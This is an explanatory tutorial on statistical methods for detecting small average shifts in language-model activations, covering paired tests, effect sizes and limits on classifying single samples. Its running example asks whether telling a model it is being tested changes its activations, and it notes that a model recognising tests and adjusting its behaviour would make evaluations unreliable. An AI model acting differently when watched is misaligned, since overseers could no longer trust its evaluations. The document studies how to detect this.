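# Detecting small average differences in model activations when single samples cannot be classified

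## Activations, matched queries and the two questions one can ask

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, a list of often several thousand numbers, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers call these vectors activations. They contain much of the information the model has computed from the text so far, so researchers compare them to learn whether a change in the model's circumstances, such as an extra sentence in its instructions, alters its internal computation.

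Sometimes the extra sentence changes activations far less than they ordinarily vary between inputs, so nobody could tell from a single activation whether the sentence was present. But if the sentence tends to shift activations in the same direction, averaging over a few hundred inputs can reveal the shift. The statistical methods for detecting it are old, though applying them to vectors with thousands of entries has some pitfalls, and a positive result is easy to overinterpret.

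### Recording the same query twice

An activation is identified by its layer and token position. Researchers usually record activations from the residual stream, which *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes as the sequence of vectors that each layer reads and adds to. The model's design fixes the length of each vector, which is 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 2 7B.

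Activations depend on the layer and token position at which they are recorded. In the experiments of *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026), changing the prompt moved activations further in deeper layers. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) plotted activations for answers that did and did not refuse a request. The two kinds formed visible groups at layer 10 of Llama 2 7B Chat, but not at layer 9. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied true and false statements and recorded activations at the closing punctuation mark. It noted that at the last word, the largest variation sometimes reflected only which word it was, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. An experimenter therefore picks one layer and one position and uses them for every recording.

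A query is one input whose activation the experimenter records. A condition is one of the two circumstances being compared, such as a prompt with or without an added sentence. Recording the same query under both conditions gives a matched pair. Panickssery and colleagues built each pair from one multiple-choice question, so its two members differ only in the answer letter at the end. *Representation Without Control* (2026) used 756 matched pairs to contrast outcomes that exist only on paper with outcomes already settled, in settings that ranged from casinos to expense claims. The activations were recorded at layer 18 of Google's Gemma 3 4B.

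Matching cancels whatever the two members of a pair have in common, such as topic, length and phrasing, which account for most of the difference between one query's activation and another's. It cannot cancel anything that changes along with the condition. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their activations by whether the final letter was A or B, but this separation came from the format and was not evidence about behaviour. If they had always put the behaviour of interest under A, they would have measured the difference between the letters.

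### A worked case in two dimensions

Suppose each of a model's activations had only two entries, so that we could plot it as a point on paper. An experimenter records the activations for four queries, first without an added sentence and then with it.

| Query | Activation without | Activation with | Projection without | Projection with | Projected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | (15, 0) | 6 | 9 | 3 |
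| 2 | (0, 20) | (0, 25) | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | (20, 20) | (25, 25) | 28 | 35 | 7 |
| 4 | (30, 40) | (32, 46) | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| Average | (15, 20) | (18, 24) | 25 | 30 | 5 |

The centroid of a condition is the average of its activations, taken entry by entry. Here the centroids are (15, 20) without the sentence and (18, 24) with it. Subtracting the first from the second gives the centroid difference, (3, 4), which points in the direction the sentence moves activations on average.

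The remaining columns come from projection, which gives a single number for how far each activation lies along a chosen direction. The arrow (3, 4) has length 5, by Pythagoras, so dividing it by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8). Projecting an activation means multiplying each of its entries by the matching entry of the direction and adding the products. For query 1 without the sentence, that is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 6. With the sentence it is 9, so the projected difference for that pair is 3. The four projected differences average 5, exactly the length of the centroid difference, because averaging the projected differences gives the same result as projecting the average difference. The calculation is the same for activations with 4,096 entries.

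### Two questions about the same numbers

The first question is which condition a given activation came from, which is a classification problem. Suppose we see one of the eight projections in the table without its label. The natural rule is to guess "with the sentence" if the projection is above 27.5, halfway between the two averages. This rule gets four of the eight right, no better than chance, because projections differ far more between queries than the sentence changes the projection for any one query.

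The detection question is whether the two conditions differ on average, and the last column of the table is the useful one for answering it. The projected differences in that column all lie between 3 and 7. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies models that read values off bar charts, summarises paired differences by their mean and the fraction of them above zero. Both measures suit this case too. In the table, the mean is 5 and all four differences are positive.

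Some real activations are easy to classify, while others are like the cases in the table. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) projected activations from Llama 2 7B onto the line between the two centroids for each of 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. The two groups of projections separated completely for some sets, but overlapped so heavily for others that a single activation was a poor guide to its group.

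With only four pairs, the differences might all come out positive by luck even if the added sentence had no effect on average. Statisticians handle this by stating a null hypothesis, the claim that there is no effect. Here, that means the projected difference averages zero over all the queries the experimenter might have used. *Compared to What?* (2026) does something similar for model outputs, using a paired test of whether a targeted edit to a prompt changes the outputs more than a baseline edit to the same prompt does.

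The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that each projected difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. All four would then share a sign in 2 cases out of 16, which gives a p-value of 0.125. That is above the usual 0.05 threshold, too high to reject the null hypothesis; six pairs all sharing a sign would have given 0.03. The calculation holds only if the direction was computed from other queries, because projections onto a sample's own centroid difference necessarily favour a positive average.

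The standard deviation measures roughly how far a typical value lies from the average. The standard error measures how far the average itself would typically fall from the true value if someone repeated the whole experiment with fresh queries. For independent values, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of values. In the table, single projections have a standard deviation of about 20 within each condition, but the projected differences have a standard deviation of only 1.8, so the standard error of their average is 1.8 / √4, or 0.9. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) divides an average difference by a standard deviation to show how large the effect is, and by a standard error to show how strong the evidence is. More queries shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation about the same, so there can be very strong evidence for a very small effect.

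*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) illustrates how much matching contributes. It compares two kinds of training data, labelled insecure and educational, by how far a small training step on each would move a score read on the same prompts. (The score is not a projection of activations, but the arithmetic of pairing is the same.) The two sets of readings correlate at 0.9876. Their means differ by 0.08 standard deviations when the readings are treated as unrelated samples, but when they are paired by prompt, the average difference is 0.50 of the standard deviation of the differences. The second figure is larger because pairing removes the variation that the two sets share.

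### Where the practice comes from

Brain researchers faced the same problem decades before language models existed. An electrode on the scalp records the response to a stimulus together with the brain's ongoing electrical activity. *A Small Electronic Analog Averager and Variance Computer*, an early MIT report, notes that when this background is at least as large as the response, finding the response by eye is often difficult or impossible. In 1947 the English physiologist George Duncan Dawson addressed this by photographing many oscilloscope traces on the same piece of film. Activity that followed the stimulus at a fixed delay darkened the same part of the film each time, while random activity fell in different places and left only faint marks. *Seventy years since the invention of the averaging technique in Neurophysiology* (Hernández Fustes, Kay and colleagues, 2021) reproduces his picture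 of 50 successive responses to stimulation of a nerve at the wrist.

By 1951 Dawson had a machine that added up the responses electrically. The engineer Franklin Offner, who saw it that year, recalled in his tribute, *George Duncan Dawson* (1984), that one could keep stimulating until the signal stood out from the background. He also remembered Dawson crediting someone in the early nineteenth century who had added up years of atmospheric tide measurements to show the moon's pull.

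Averaging over trials is still routine in the field, and using more trials makes a small effect easier to detect. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites an analysis of a half-microvolt effect in 24 people, in which going from 45 to 90 trials raised the chance of a significant result from about 0.54 to about 0.89. The method assumes that the noise in one trial is uncorrelated with the noise in the next, as *Brain responses vary in duration-modeling strategies and challenges* states.

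The parallel between brain recordings and language models is close but imperfect. A model run twice on the same text gives the same activation, apart from small rounding effects, whereas a brain recording differs each time the stimulus is repeated. For models, variation among the queries takes the place of this noise, and the experimenter chooses the queries.

Turner and colleagues name two forerunners of their method. One is image generators in which a shift along one direction produced smiles. The other is word2vec, a 2013 method that represents words as vectors, which can be added and subtracted to capture some analogies. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for one prompt, such as "Hate", from those for another, such as "Love", and added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote, to push the text towards "Love". Researchers call a vector used this way a steering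 vector. At about the same time, Kenneth Li and colleagues steered models towards truthful answers by shifting activations along the line between the average activations for true and false statements.

Marks and Tegmark then studied such directions systematically. They subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. In the larger models, the resulting direction sorted statements about as accurately as directions from more elaborate methods. In seven of eight comparisons, shifting activations along this direction also had a stronger effect on whether the model labelled a statement true or false than shifting them along the alternatives. This is some reason to prefer the plain difference of averages, though the evidence comes from one family of models and simple factual statements.

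Panickssery and colleagues replaced Turner's single pair with hundreds, to reduce the noise in the vector by averaging. Braun and colleagues later found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 random samples varied widely from one draw to the next, while those from 200 to 500 samples were nearly identical. People now use the name "difference of means" loosely. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which averages over about 50 pairs, points out that Andy Zou and colleagues used a different construction, taking the main axis of variation among the paired differences instead of their mean.

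### An experiment with 200 queries

Consider an experimenter who wants to know whether telling a model that it is being tested changes its activations. She takes 200 requests like those users send and records the model's activations on each one twice, once unchanged and once with a sentence in the instructions announcing an evaluation. Several groups have looked for such signals, because a model that recognised a test and adjusted its behaviour would make the test results unreliable. The usual score measures how well new activations separate along the difference between the two averages. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that, in every model family tested, whether this score rose or fell with model size depended on how the prompts were worded. The exact sentence is therefore part of the condition, and a result obtained with one announcement may not carry over to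 another.

The figures in this experiment are invented. It has 200 matched queries, and each activation has 4,096 entries. Along the direction in which the two conditions truly differ, the sentence shifts the average projection by 0.2 times the standard deviation of single projections within one condition. The two projections of a query correlate at 0.9, so a query that projects high without the sentence nearly always projects high with it. We also assume that the queries are independent and that the projections are normally distributed.

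A shift of 0.2 standard deviations is small. For the heights of adult men, it is about a centimetre and a half. If the average heights of two groups of men differ by that little, knowing a man's height barely helps you guess which group he belongs to.

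## Why a difference can be detected when no sample can be classified

The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual values within a group. It is about 0.2 both for the heights of the two groups of men and for the projections in the experiment with 200 queries.

Research on steering vectors uses almost the same measure, called the discriminability index, or d′, which equals d when both conditions have the same spread. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) projected activations onto the line between two centroids and divided the distance between the averages by the square root of the mean variance. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses the same index.

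### How well one projection can be classified

Suppose the projections are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both conditions. We can subtract the average projection without the added sentence from every projection, then divide by the standard deviation. The projections without the sentence then follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those with it follow a curve of the same shape centred on d.

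If both conditions are equally common, the best guess for any projection is the condition whose curve is higher at that point. The curves cross halfway between the averages, so the best rule is to guess "with the sentence" above d/2 and "without" below it. This rule misclassifies a projection recorded with the sentence only if it falls more than d/2 below its own average. The chance of a correct guess is therefore Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. By symmetry, the chance is the same for a projection recorded without the sentence, so Φ(d/2) is the best possible accuracy. At d = 0.2 it is Φ(0.1), or about 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

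Accuracy depends on the threshold and on how common each condition is, so researchers often report the AUC (also written AUROC) instead. This is the chance that a random projection from one condition is higher than a random one from the other. The difference between two such projections has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of independent values add. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, Φ(d/√2), which is 0.556 at d = 0.2.

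| d | Best accuracy, Φ(d/2) | AUC, Φ(d/√2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.638 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.760 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.921 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.983 |

### Why more queries help with detection only

Neither formula includes the number of queries. The experimenter can learn where to put the threshold by recording more activations, but this does not reduce the noise in the one activation she wants to classify.

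Averages behave differently, because the noise in separate queries partly cancels. Suppose she used different queries for the two conditions, 200 for each. The standard error of the difference between the two averages would be √(2/200), or 0.1 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.2 would be two standard errors. That is just about the usual threshold for significance, and roughly half of such experiments would reach it. With 800 queries per condition the shift would be four standard errors, and nearly all of them would. With 20,000 it would be twenty, leaving no reasonable doubt that the conditions differ, and the best accuracy for a single projection would still be 54%. (Matching the queries makes the standard error smaller still.)

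*Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (Ranjan, Teru and colleagues, 2026) contains an extreme case. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each layer has many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Speculative decoding speeds up such a model by having a faster model draft several tokens. The large model then checks them all at once and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Some of this checking would be unnecessary if there were an early sign that a token would be rejected. The study examined whether the choice of experts provides one.

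For each drafted token, they calculated the share of its experts that the previous token had also used. They then compared accepted tokens with the first rejected token in each draft, so that the previous token was an accepted one in both groups. In Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, the average share at the first drafted position was 0.447 for accepted tokens and 0.488 for rejected ones. Over the three positions, the size of d was 0.29, 0.38 and 0.37, and the p-values ranged from about 10⁻⁷⁸ to 10⁻¹²⁸.

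Even so, the two distributions overlapped by about 85%, which is what the normal model gives for d = 0.38. The best accuracy at that d is about 58%. Ranjan and colleagues concluded that expert routing was unlikely to predict reliably whether a particular token would be rejected. The p-values are so small because each group had thousands of tokens. They are probably too small, since tokens from the same text are not independent. In a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, the difference at the first position was significant at p = 0.002 with a d of only 0.06, enough for an accuracy of 51%. In Mixtral, another mixture-of-experts model, the difference was significant in the opposite direction.

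### Three meanings of "cannot be classified"

The expert-routing result concerns a single number for each token. A classifier with access to the whole activation might do better, so it matters what "cannot be classified" means. It may mean that the two conditions overlap along the centroid difference, that no classifier trained on the available data does much better than guessing, or that nobody could classify the samples even if they knew both distributions exactly. Only the last claim is about the activations alone, because the other two also depend on the choice of direction or the amount of data.

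Activations can overlap along the centroid difference and still be easy to classify. Suppose an activation has two entries, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a condition. The added sentence raises the first entry by 0.2 on average and leaves the second unchanged. The centroid difference then points along the first entry, where d is 0.2 and the best accuracy is 54%. Suppose also that the noise in the two entries has a correlation of 0.995. The second entry gives no information about the condition on its own, but it is a good measurement of the noise in the first. Subtracting it from the first entry removes most of the noise and none of the shift. The result has a standard deviation of 0.1 and still moves by 0.2, so d is 2 and the accuracy is 84%.

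Linear discriminant analysis does this for any number of entries. It multiplies the centroid difference by the inverse of the noise covariance matrix, the table of how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. If both distributions are normal with the same covariance, no other rule does better. When the noise is equally large in every entry and uncorrelated between entries, the method gives the same direction as the centroid difference. In that case, 54% would be the limit for the experiment with 200 queries, but if the noise is correlated, another direction might do better.

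Real activations seem to behave similarly, though the evidence varies in quality. Braun and colleagues found heavy overlap along the centroid difference for some of their 36 sets of questions. In his thesis, Braun trained two kinds of linear classifier on activations from the same model. Along the directions these classifiers learned, even those sets showed little or no overlap.

However, he measured this separation on the same activations he had used for training, 500 from each condition. Each activation has 4,096 entries. With more entries than points, a linear boundary can almost always split the points perfectly, even if their labels were assigned by tossing a coin. The result therefore doesn't measure how well the classifiers would do on new activations.

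Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, did test on new activations. They took true and false answers from three datasets and recorded the last-token activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They estimated the centroid difference from four fifths of the examples and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every example had been in the test set.

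This shift was much larger than the one in the experiment with 200 queries. Along the centroid difference, d was between 1.2 and 1.6, for which the normal model predicts an AUC between 0.80 and 0.87. The measured AUCs for the nine combinations of model and dataset ranged from 0.802 to 0.873 and averaged 0.834. A single activation is therefore fairly informative, although this direction accounts for less than 3% of the total variance.

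A logistic regression on all the entries did even better, with an average AUC of 0.952. The centroid difference therefore understates how well one can classify, even here, where it works well. Lee and colleagues also tried a version of linear discriminant analysis that stabilises its estimate of the noise covariance. It reached 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap between the centroid difference and logistic regression, so most of the improvement probably comes from removing correlated noise, as in the two-entry example.

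They also found that detection fell to chance, an AUC of 0.499, once they removed the component along the centroid difference from every activation. They take this as confirmation that the shift is necessary for detection. But this result is close to automatic for a linear classifier, which relies on the two conditions having different averages, because the removal makes those averages equal. Deleting the first entry in the two-entry example would have the same effect. The result doesn't show whether a non-linear classifier could use differences in the shape of the two distributions. The study also used answers supplied by the datasets, so its conclusions may not apply to errors that a model makes in its own writing.

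### How large a shift each task needs

How well a trained classifier can do depends on both the number of entries and the number of queries. In the simplest case, each of p entries has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The experimenter records n separate queries in each condition, and the condition moves the average activation by a total distance δ. Then d equals δ along the true direction of the shift, and no other direction gives a larger d.

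A shift is easiest to detect when its direction is known in advance. An analyst can then project every activation onto that direction and compare the two groups' averages. With n independent samples per group and unit variance along the direction, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/n), so a shift of size δ can be detected once δ is well above 1/√n. The number of entries in each activation doesn't affect this threshold, because the comparison uses only this direction.

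If she doesn't know the direction, she can check whether the centroid difference is longer than noise alone would make it. Each of its p entries contains noise with a variance of 2/n, so its squared length is δ² + 2p/n on average. She can subtract 2p/n, but the squared length also varies randomly by an amount of the order of √p/n, so δ² has to be larger than that for her to detect the difference.

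Detecting a shift is much easier than finding its direction. The centroid difference is the true shift, of length δ, plus random noise of length about √(2p/n). The noise is larger than the shift unless δ² is above about p/n, which is √p times the value needed for detection.

Classifying a single activation requires a δ of at least about 1, even for someone who knows the direction exactly. The table gives these thresholds for 200 queries per condition and 4,096 entries, omitting constant factors.

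| Task | Requirement | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a shift along a known direction | δ above 1/√n | 0.07 |
| Detect a shift in an unknown direction | δ² above √p/n | 0.57 |
| Classify one activation, direction known | δ above 1 | 1 |
| Estimate the direction well | δ² above p/n | 4.5 |

If the noise had this simple form, someone who had chosen the right direction beforehand could detect the shift of 0.2 with 200 queries, but someone looking for a difference of any kind would probably miss it. Matching the queries lowers every threshold that depends on n, but a shift of 0.2 would still be hard to find without knowing the direction.

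With a larger shift, such as δ = 2, a classifier can lose much of its accuracy because it has to learn the direction from the data. Someone who knew the true direction would classify 84% of activations correctly. If the experimenter instead used the centroid difference from her 200 activations per condition, her direction would be mostly noise. The conditions would differ by only 0.6 standard deviations along it, so she would classify only 62% of new activations correctly. With 20,000 activations per condition, she would classify 83% correctly. Yet her original 200 would be plenty for detecting the shift, since the squared length of the centroid difference would be more than four standard deviations above what noise alone would produce. A classifier can therefore perform poorly even when the difference between the conditions is clear and someone who knew the true direction could tell them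 apart quite well.

These figures are only a rough guide because the noise in real activations is neither independent nor equal in every direction. The requirement for a known direction depends only on the noise along that direction. The requirements for an unknown direction depend on how the noise is spread over all the other directions, so counting the entries can be misleading.

### When the useful features cannot be found

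A shift that affects only a few entries should be easier for a classifier to use, because it could find those entries and ignore the rest. Statisticians have worked out when this is possible for "rare and weak" features, meaning that only a few features differ between the two populations and those few differ only slightly. A feature here is any measured number, such as one entry of an activation or the activity of one gene.

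*Sparse classification boundaries* (Ingster, Pouet and Tsybakov, 2009) models two populations with p features and independent normal noise. The first population has an average of zero on every feature. The second has an average of *a* on about p^(1−β) features and zero on the rest, where β is between 0 and 1 and a higher β means that fewer features differ. The experimenter sees m examples from the second population and must decide which population a new example comes from.

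If she knows which features are useful, all that matters is the total length of the shift. Classification becomes perfect as that length grows and hopeless as it shrinks to zero. If she doesn't know, the answer depends on how rare they are. When more than about √p features are useful, she can simply add up all the features, because the shifts all have the same sign. When fewer are useful and the examples are few compared with the features, the boundary lies at

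a = φ(β) × √(log p / (m + 1)),

where log is the natural logarithm and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The function φ(β) is √(2β − 1) for β up to 3/4, and √2 × (1 − √(1 − β)) above that. If a is above the boundary by a fixed proportion, there is a rule whose error rate goes to zero as the number of features grows. If a is below it by a fixed proportion, no rule does better than guessing in the limit.

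Suppose there are a million features, of which 100 are useful (β = 2/3), and the experimenter has nine examples. Under the formula, the boundary is a shift of 0.68 standard deviations per useful feature. The combined shift across all 100 has length 6.8 (0.68 × √100), so someone who knew which features to use would classify a sample correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

The average of nine examples still has a standard error of 1/3, so about 20,000 of the useless features will have an average above 0.68 by luck, and the experimenter cannot pick out the 100 useful ones among them. Once the shift exceeds about 3.5 standard deviations per feature, the useful features are clearly separated from all the others and the problem becomes easy. The theorem describes the limit as the number of features grows to infinity, so with a million features the change around 0.68 should be gradual.

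In this setting, the difference between the populations is also hard to detect. Ingster and colleagues point out that with no training examples, their boundary is the same as the one for detecting whether a single example contains any shift. Applying that boundary to the average of the nine examples gives a required shift of about 0.72, nearly the same as for classification. The rare-and-weak model therefore shows that classification can fail for lack of data even when the two distributions hardly overlap, but not that detection can be easy when classification is impossible.

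*Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (Moryoussef and Kipnis, 2026) extends the theory to more than two classes. The boundary stays the same for a fixed number of classes, but it rises if the number of classes grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of features. The paper also proves that a fairly simple procedure works whenever any procedure can. The procedure tests each feature separately, sorts the p-values, and sets a cut-off where the number of small p-values most exceeds the number expected by chance, relative to the expected random variation. It then compares a new example with the class averages on the features that pass this cut-off. Its accuracy approaches 100% everywhere above the boundary as the number of features grows.

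The theory applies to a language model only if the condition changes few entries of the activation. In the hallucination study, the condition changed more than a few. Lee and colleagues got an AUC of 0.840 using 100 randomly chosen entries out of roughly 4,000, which would be very unlikely if only a handful of the 4,000 were useful.

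## The paired test along a direction fixed in advance

With 200 queries, the experimenter has a good chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations only if she knows its direction. She can estimate the direction from a separate batch of queries, since one computed from the tested queries would bias the test toward a positive result. She records the model's activations on the separate batch with and without the sentence announcing an evaluation, computes the difference between the two centroids, and keeps that direction fixed. *Representation Without Control* used this procedure, computing its direction only from the 756 matched pairs and then projecting other pairs onto it, including 40 written by a DeepSeek model.

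### The steps of the test

Call the held-out direction w. The test then goes as follows.

1. For each query, she records the activation without the sentence and the activation with it, at the same layer and token position.
2. She subtracts the first activation from the second, entry by entry, which leaves a vector of 4,096 differences.
3. She projects this vector onto w. The result is the projected difference for that query.
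4. She averages the 200 projected differences.
5. She computes their standard deviation and divides it by √200 to get the standard error of the average.
6. She divides the average by the standard error and compares the result with the t distribution.

For n pairs, the last two steps amount to

t = √n × (mean of the projected differences) / (their standard deviation).

Projecting first and then subtracting gives the same number. The length of w doesn't matter either, because it scales the mean and the standard deviation equally.

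The t distribution resembles the normal bell curve but has heavier tails, which allow for error in the standard deviation the experimenter estimates from the same differences. The tails are heavier when there are fewer degrees of freedom, which here equal n − 1. With 199 degrees of freedom, a p-value below 0.05 requires a t beyond ±1.97, almost the same as the normal distribution's ±1.96. With three degrees of freedom, it requires a t beyond ±3.18.

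If the direction in the two-dimensional example had come from other queries, its average of 5 and standard error of 0.91 would give a t of 5.5 and a p-value of 0.012.

If a recording fails under one condition, the paired test must drop both members of the pair. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) compares the scores a model gives while playing the same 100 personas in every condition. Strong steering makes some answers unreadable, which reduces the number of usable pairs. This can bias the comparison as well as weaken it, because the remaining personas may be the ones that steering affects least.

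### What pairing gains

The effect size d_z is the mean of the projected differences divided by their standard deviation. The z refers to the difference between two measurements. Since t = √n × d_z, collecting more pairs raises t but leaves d_z about the same. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* describes d_z as a signal-to-noise ratio for the sample and t as one for the sample's mean.

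The relation between d_z and d depends on ρ, the correlation between the two projections of a query. Take the standard deviation of single projections as 1 in both conditions. The variance of their difference is then 1 + 1 − 2ρ, because whatever the two projections share drops out when one is subtracted from the other. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore √(2(1 − ρ)), and

d_z = d / √(2(1 − ρ)).

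With d = 0.2 and ρ = 0.9, the projected differences have a standard deviation of 0.447, and d_z is also about 0.447. For 200 pairs, t is about 6.3 and the p-value is roughly two in a billion. With 200 separate queries for each condition, t would have been about 2.0. Pairing multiplies t by 1/√(1 − ρ), which is 3.2 here.

*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) shows the same effect with invented ratings of two films, ten for each, averaging 8.7 and 7.7. If different people rated the two films, t is 2.52 and the p-value is 0.022. If the same ten people rated both, the same ratings give a t of 4.74 and a p-value of 0.001, because people who liked one film more than others did also tended to like the other more (the correlation is 0.726).

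The formula also accounts for the large gain from pairing in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. It predicts a d_z of 0.51 from the study's unpaired effect size and correlation, and the measured value was 0.502. With 75 groups of prompts as the pairs, the measured value gives a t of about 4.3. An unpaired comparison of the same readings would have given a t of about 0.5, which is indistinguishable from noise.

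Experimenters usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the shift is real. With a 5% significance threshold, t must average about 2.8. This is the 1.96 needed for significance plus 0.84, because a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its average only 20% of the time. The experiment therefore needs about (2.8 / d_z)² pairs, plus one or two because the standard deviation is estimated. The running example needs about 40 pairs, or 80 recordings. Without pairing, it would need about 390 queries in each condition, or 780 recordings.

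| Correlation ρ | d_z when d = 0.2 | t with 200 pairs | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.12 | 1.6 | 590 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 2.0 | 390 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 6.3 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 1.41 | 20 | 7 |

When the correlation is zero, pairing does not reduce the standard error, and it halves the degrees of freedom. The lost degrees of freedom hardly matter with 200 pairs, but with five they raise the threshold for t from 2.31 to 2.78. The correlation could be zero if the experimenter recorded activations while the model wrote freely, because its two answers to one query might soon have little in common at any given token.

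Pairing helps at any correlation above zero, even though, as Lakens notes, d_z is larger than d only when the correlation is above 0.5. This makes the middle row of the table easy to misread. At ρ = 0.3, for example, d_z is only 0.17, but 200 pairs give a t of 2.4 instead of 2.0. A smaller d_z can give a larger t because the paired t is d_z × √n, while the unpaired t is d × √(n/2).

When the two measurements in a pair are negatively correlated, pairing makes the standard error larger. Switching to an unpaired test doesn't solve this, because that test would understate the uncertainty in paired data. When the correlation is positive, an unpaired test overstates the uncertainty, which is why the study of personas reports one as a conservative check.

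### What the remaining spread means

Repeated runs on the same text give essentially the same activation, so almost all of the spread in the projected differences comes from the added sentence affecting some queries more than others, rather than from measurement noise.

In the running example, the projected differences have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.447. If they are normally distributed, the sentence moves 67% of queries in the direction of the average shift and 33% the opposite way, even though t is 6.3. In the misalignment study, d_z was 0.502. A normal distribution with that d_z would have 69% of the differences above zero, and 69% of the study's 75 groups of prompts had a positive difference.

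The standard error consequently covers only fresh queries from the same source, not queries of another kind, which the sentence might affect quite differently.

### Three tests and their null hypotheses

The t-test is exact if the projected differences are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The differences don't have to be normal if there are many of them, because their average will be close to normal unless a few queries dominate it. The null hypothesis is then only that the mean is zero.

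The sign-flip test replaces the t distribution with one built from the data. The experimenter keeps the size of every projected difference, reverses each sign with probability one half, and recomputes the mean. She repeats this many times and counts how often the recomputed mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. Reversing a sign is the same as swapping the labels "with" and "without" for that query. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) uses this equivalence to compare how well two layers of a model predict each participant's brain activity.

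*Nonparametric methods controlling the median of the false discovery proportion* (2025) traces the test to Ronald Fisher's work of 1935. The test's null hypothesis is that each difference is distributed symmetrically about zero, so +0.3 is as likely as −0.3. The distribution can have any symmetric shape and can vary from query to query. *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test* (2021) states the exact result for independent values that share a centre of symmetry but may differ in spread.

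Symmetry is a strong assumption when nothing in the experiment is decided by chance. If a coin decides which of two matched patients gets a drug, that random assignment justifies flipping the signs of the differences. Here, the experimenter records every query under both conditions, so there is no random assignment. The projected difference would be zero for any query the sentence didn't affect, but nothing guarantees that increases and decreases mirror each other among the queries it did affect.

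With 200 pairs there are about 10⁶⁰ possible sign patterns, far too many to list. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which compares ways of having a model edit code, goes through every pattern for up to 20 tasks, about a million patterns, and draws 100,000 at random for 36 tasks. For B random flips, the usual p-value is

p = (c + 1) / (B + 1),

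where c is the number of flipped means at least as extreme as the observed one. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) uses this formula with B = 10,000.

Adding one to both numbers counts the observed pattern among the possibilities. Without this, software can report a p-value of zero, which is impossible when every pattern is listed. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) finds that most published p-values from such tests are too small by about 1/B. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the proofs and the conditions under which the formula is exact, including that the random draws are distinct and exclude the observed pattern.

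The smallest p-value that B random flips can give is therefore 1/(B + 1), or about 0.0001 for 10,000 flips. The misalignment study reported this minimum as the test's limit of resolution, not as an estimate. The running example would also reach the minimum, although its t-test gives a p-value of two in a billion. A minimum of 0.0001 is low enough for a single test at the 5% level, but a much stricter threshold requires more flips.

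Having few pairs also limits how small the p-value can get, even if she lists every pattern. With four pairs, it can't fall below 0.125, the value found for the two-dimensional example. The t-test gave 0.012 for the same numbers, but only because it assumes a normal distribution, which nobody can check with four values.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test discards the exact sizes of the differences and uses their ranks. The experimenter ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If positive and negative differences are equally likely at every size, this sum has a mean of n(n + 1)/4 and a standard deviation of √(n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24). For 200 pairs, the mean is 10,050 and the standard deviation is about 820. In the running example, the sum would be about 5.8 standard deviations above this mean. When the differences are normally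 distributed, the test needs only about 5% more pairs than the t-test for the same power.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test has the same exact null hypothesis as the sign-flip test, because it flips signs on the ranks of the differences instead of their sizes. The two tests behave differently when the differences are not symmetrically distributed.

| Test | Exact if the differences are | Valid with many pairs if only the mean is zero |
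|---|---|---|
| t-test | normal, with mean zero | yes, unless a few pairs dominate |
| Sign-flip test | symmetric about zero | yes, unless a few pairs dominate |
| Wilcoxon test | symmetric about zero | no |

The code-editing study repeats each sign-flip test with the Wilcoxon test and treats agreement between them as added support for a conclusion. Agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on a few extreme values, but it is less reassuring when the differences are skewed, because both tests assume symmetry.

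### When a few queries carry the mean

Suppose the sentence has no average effect on 196 of the 200 queries, whose projected differences have a standard deviation of 0.447 as before. The other four queries have huge activations, and their projected differences are each +20. These four queries alone raise the mean from 0 to 0.4, twice the shift in the running example.

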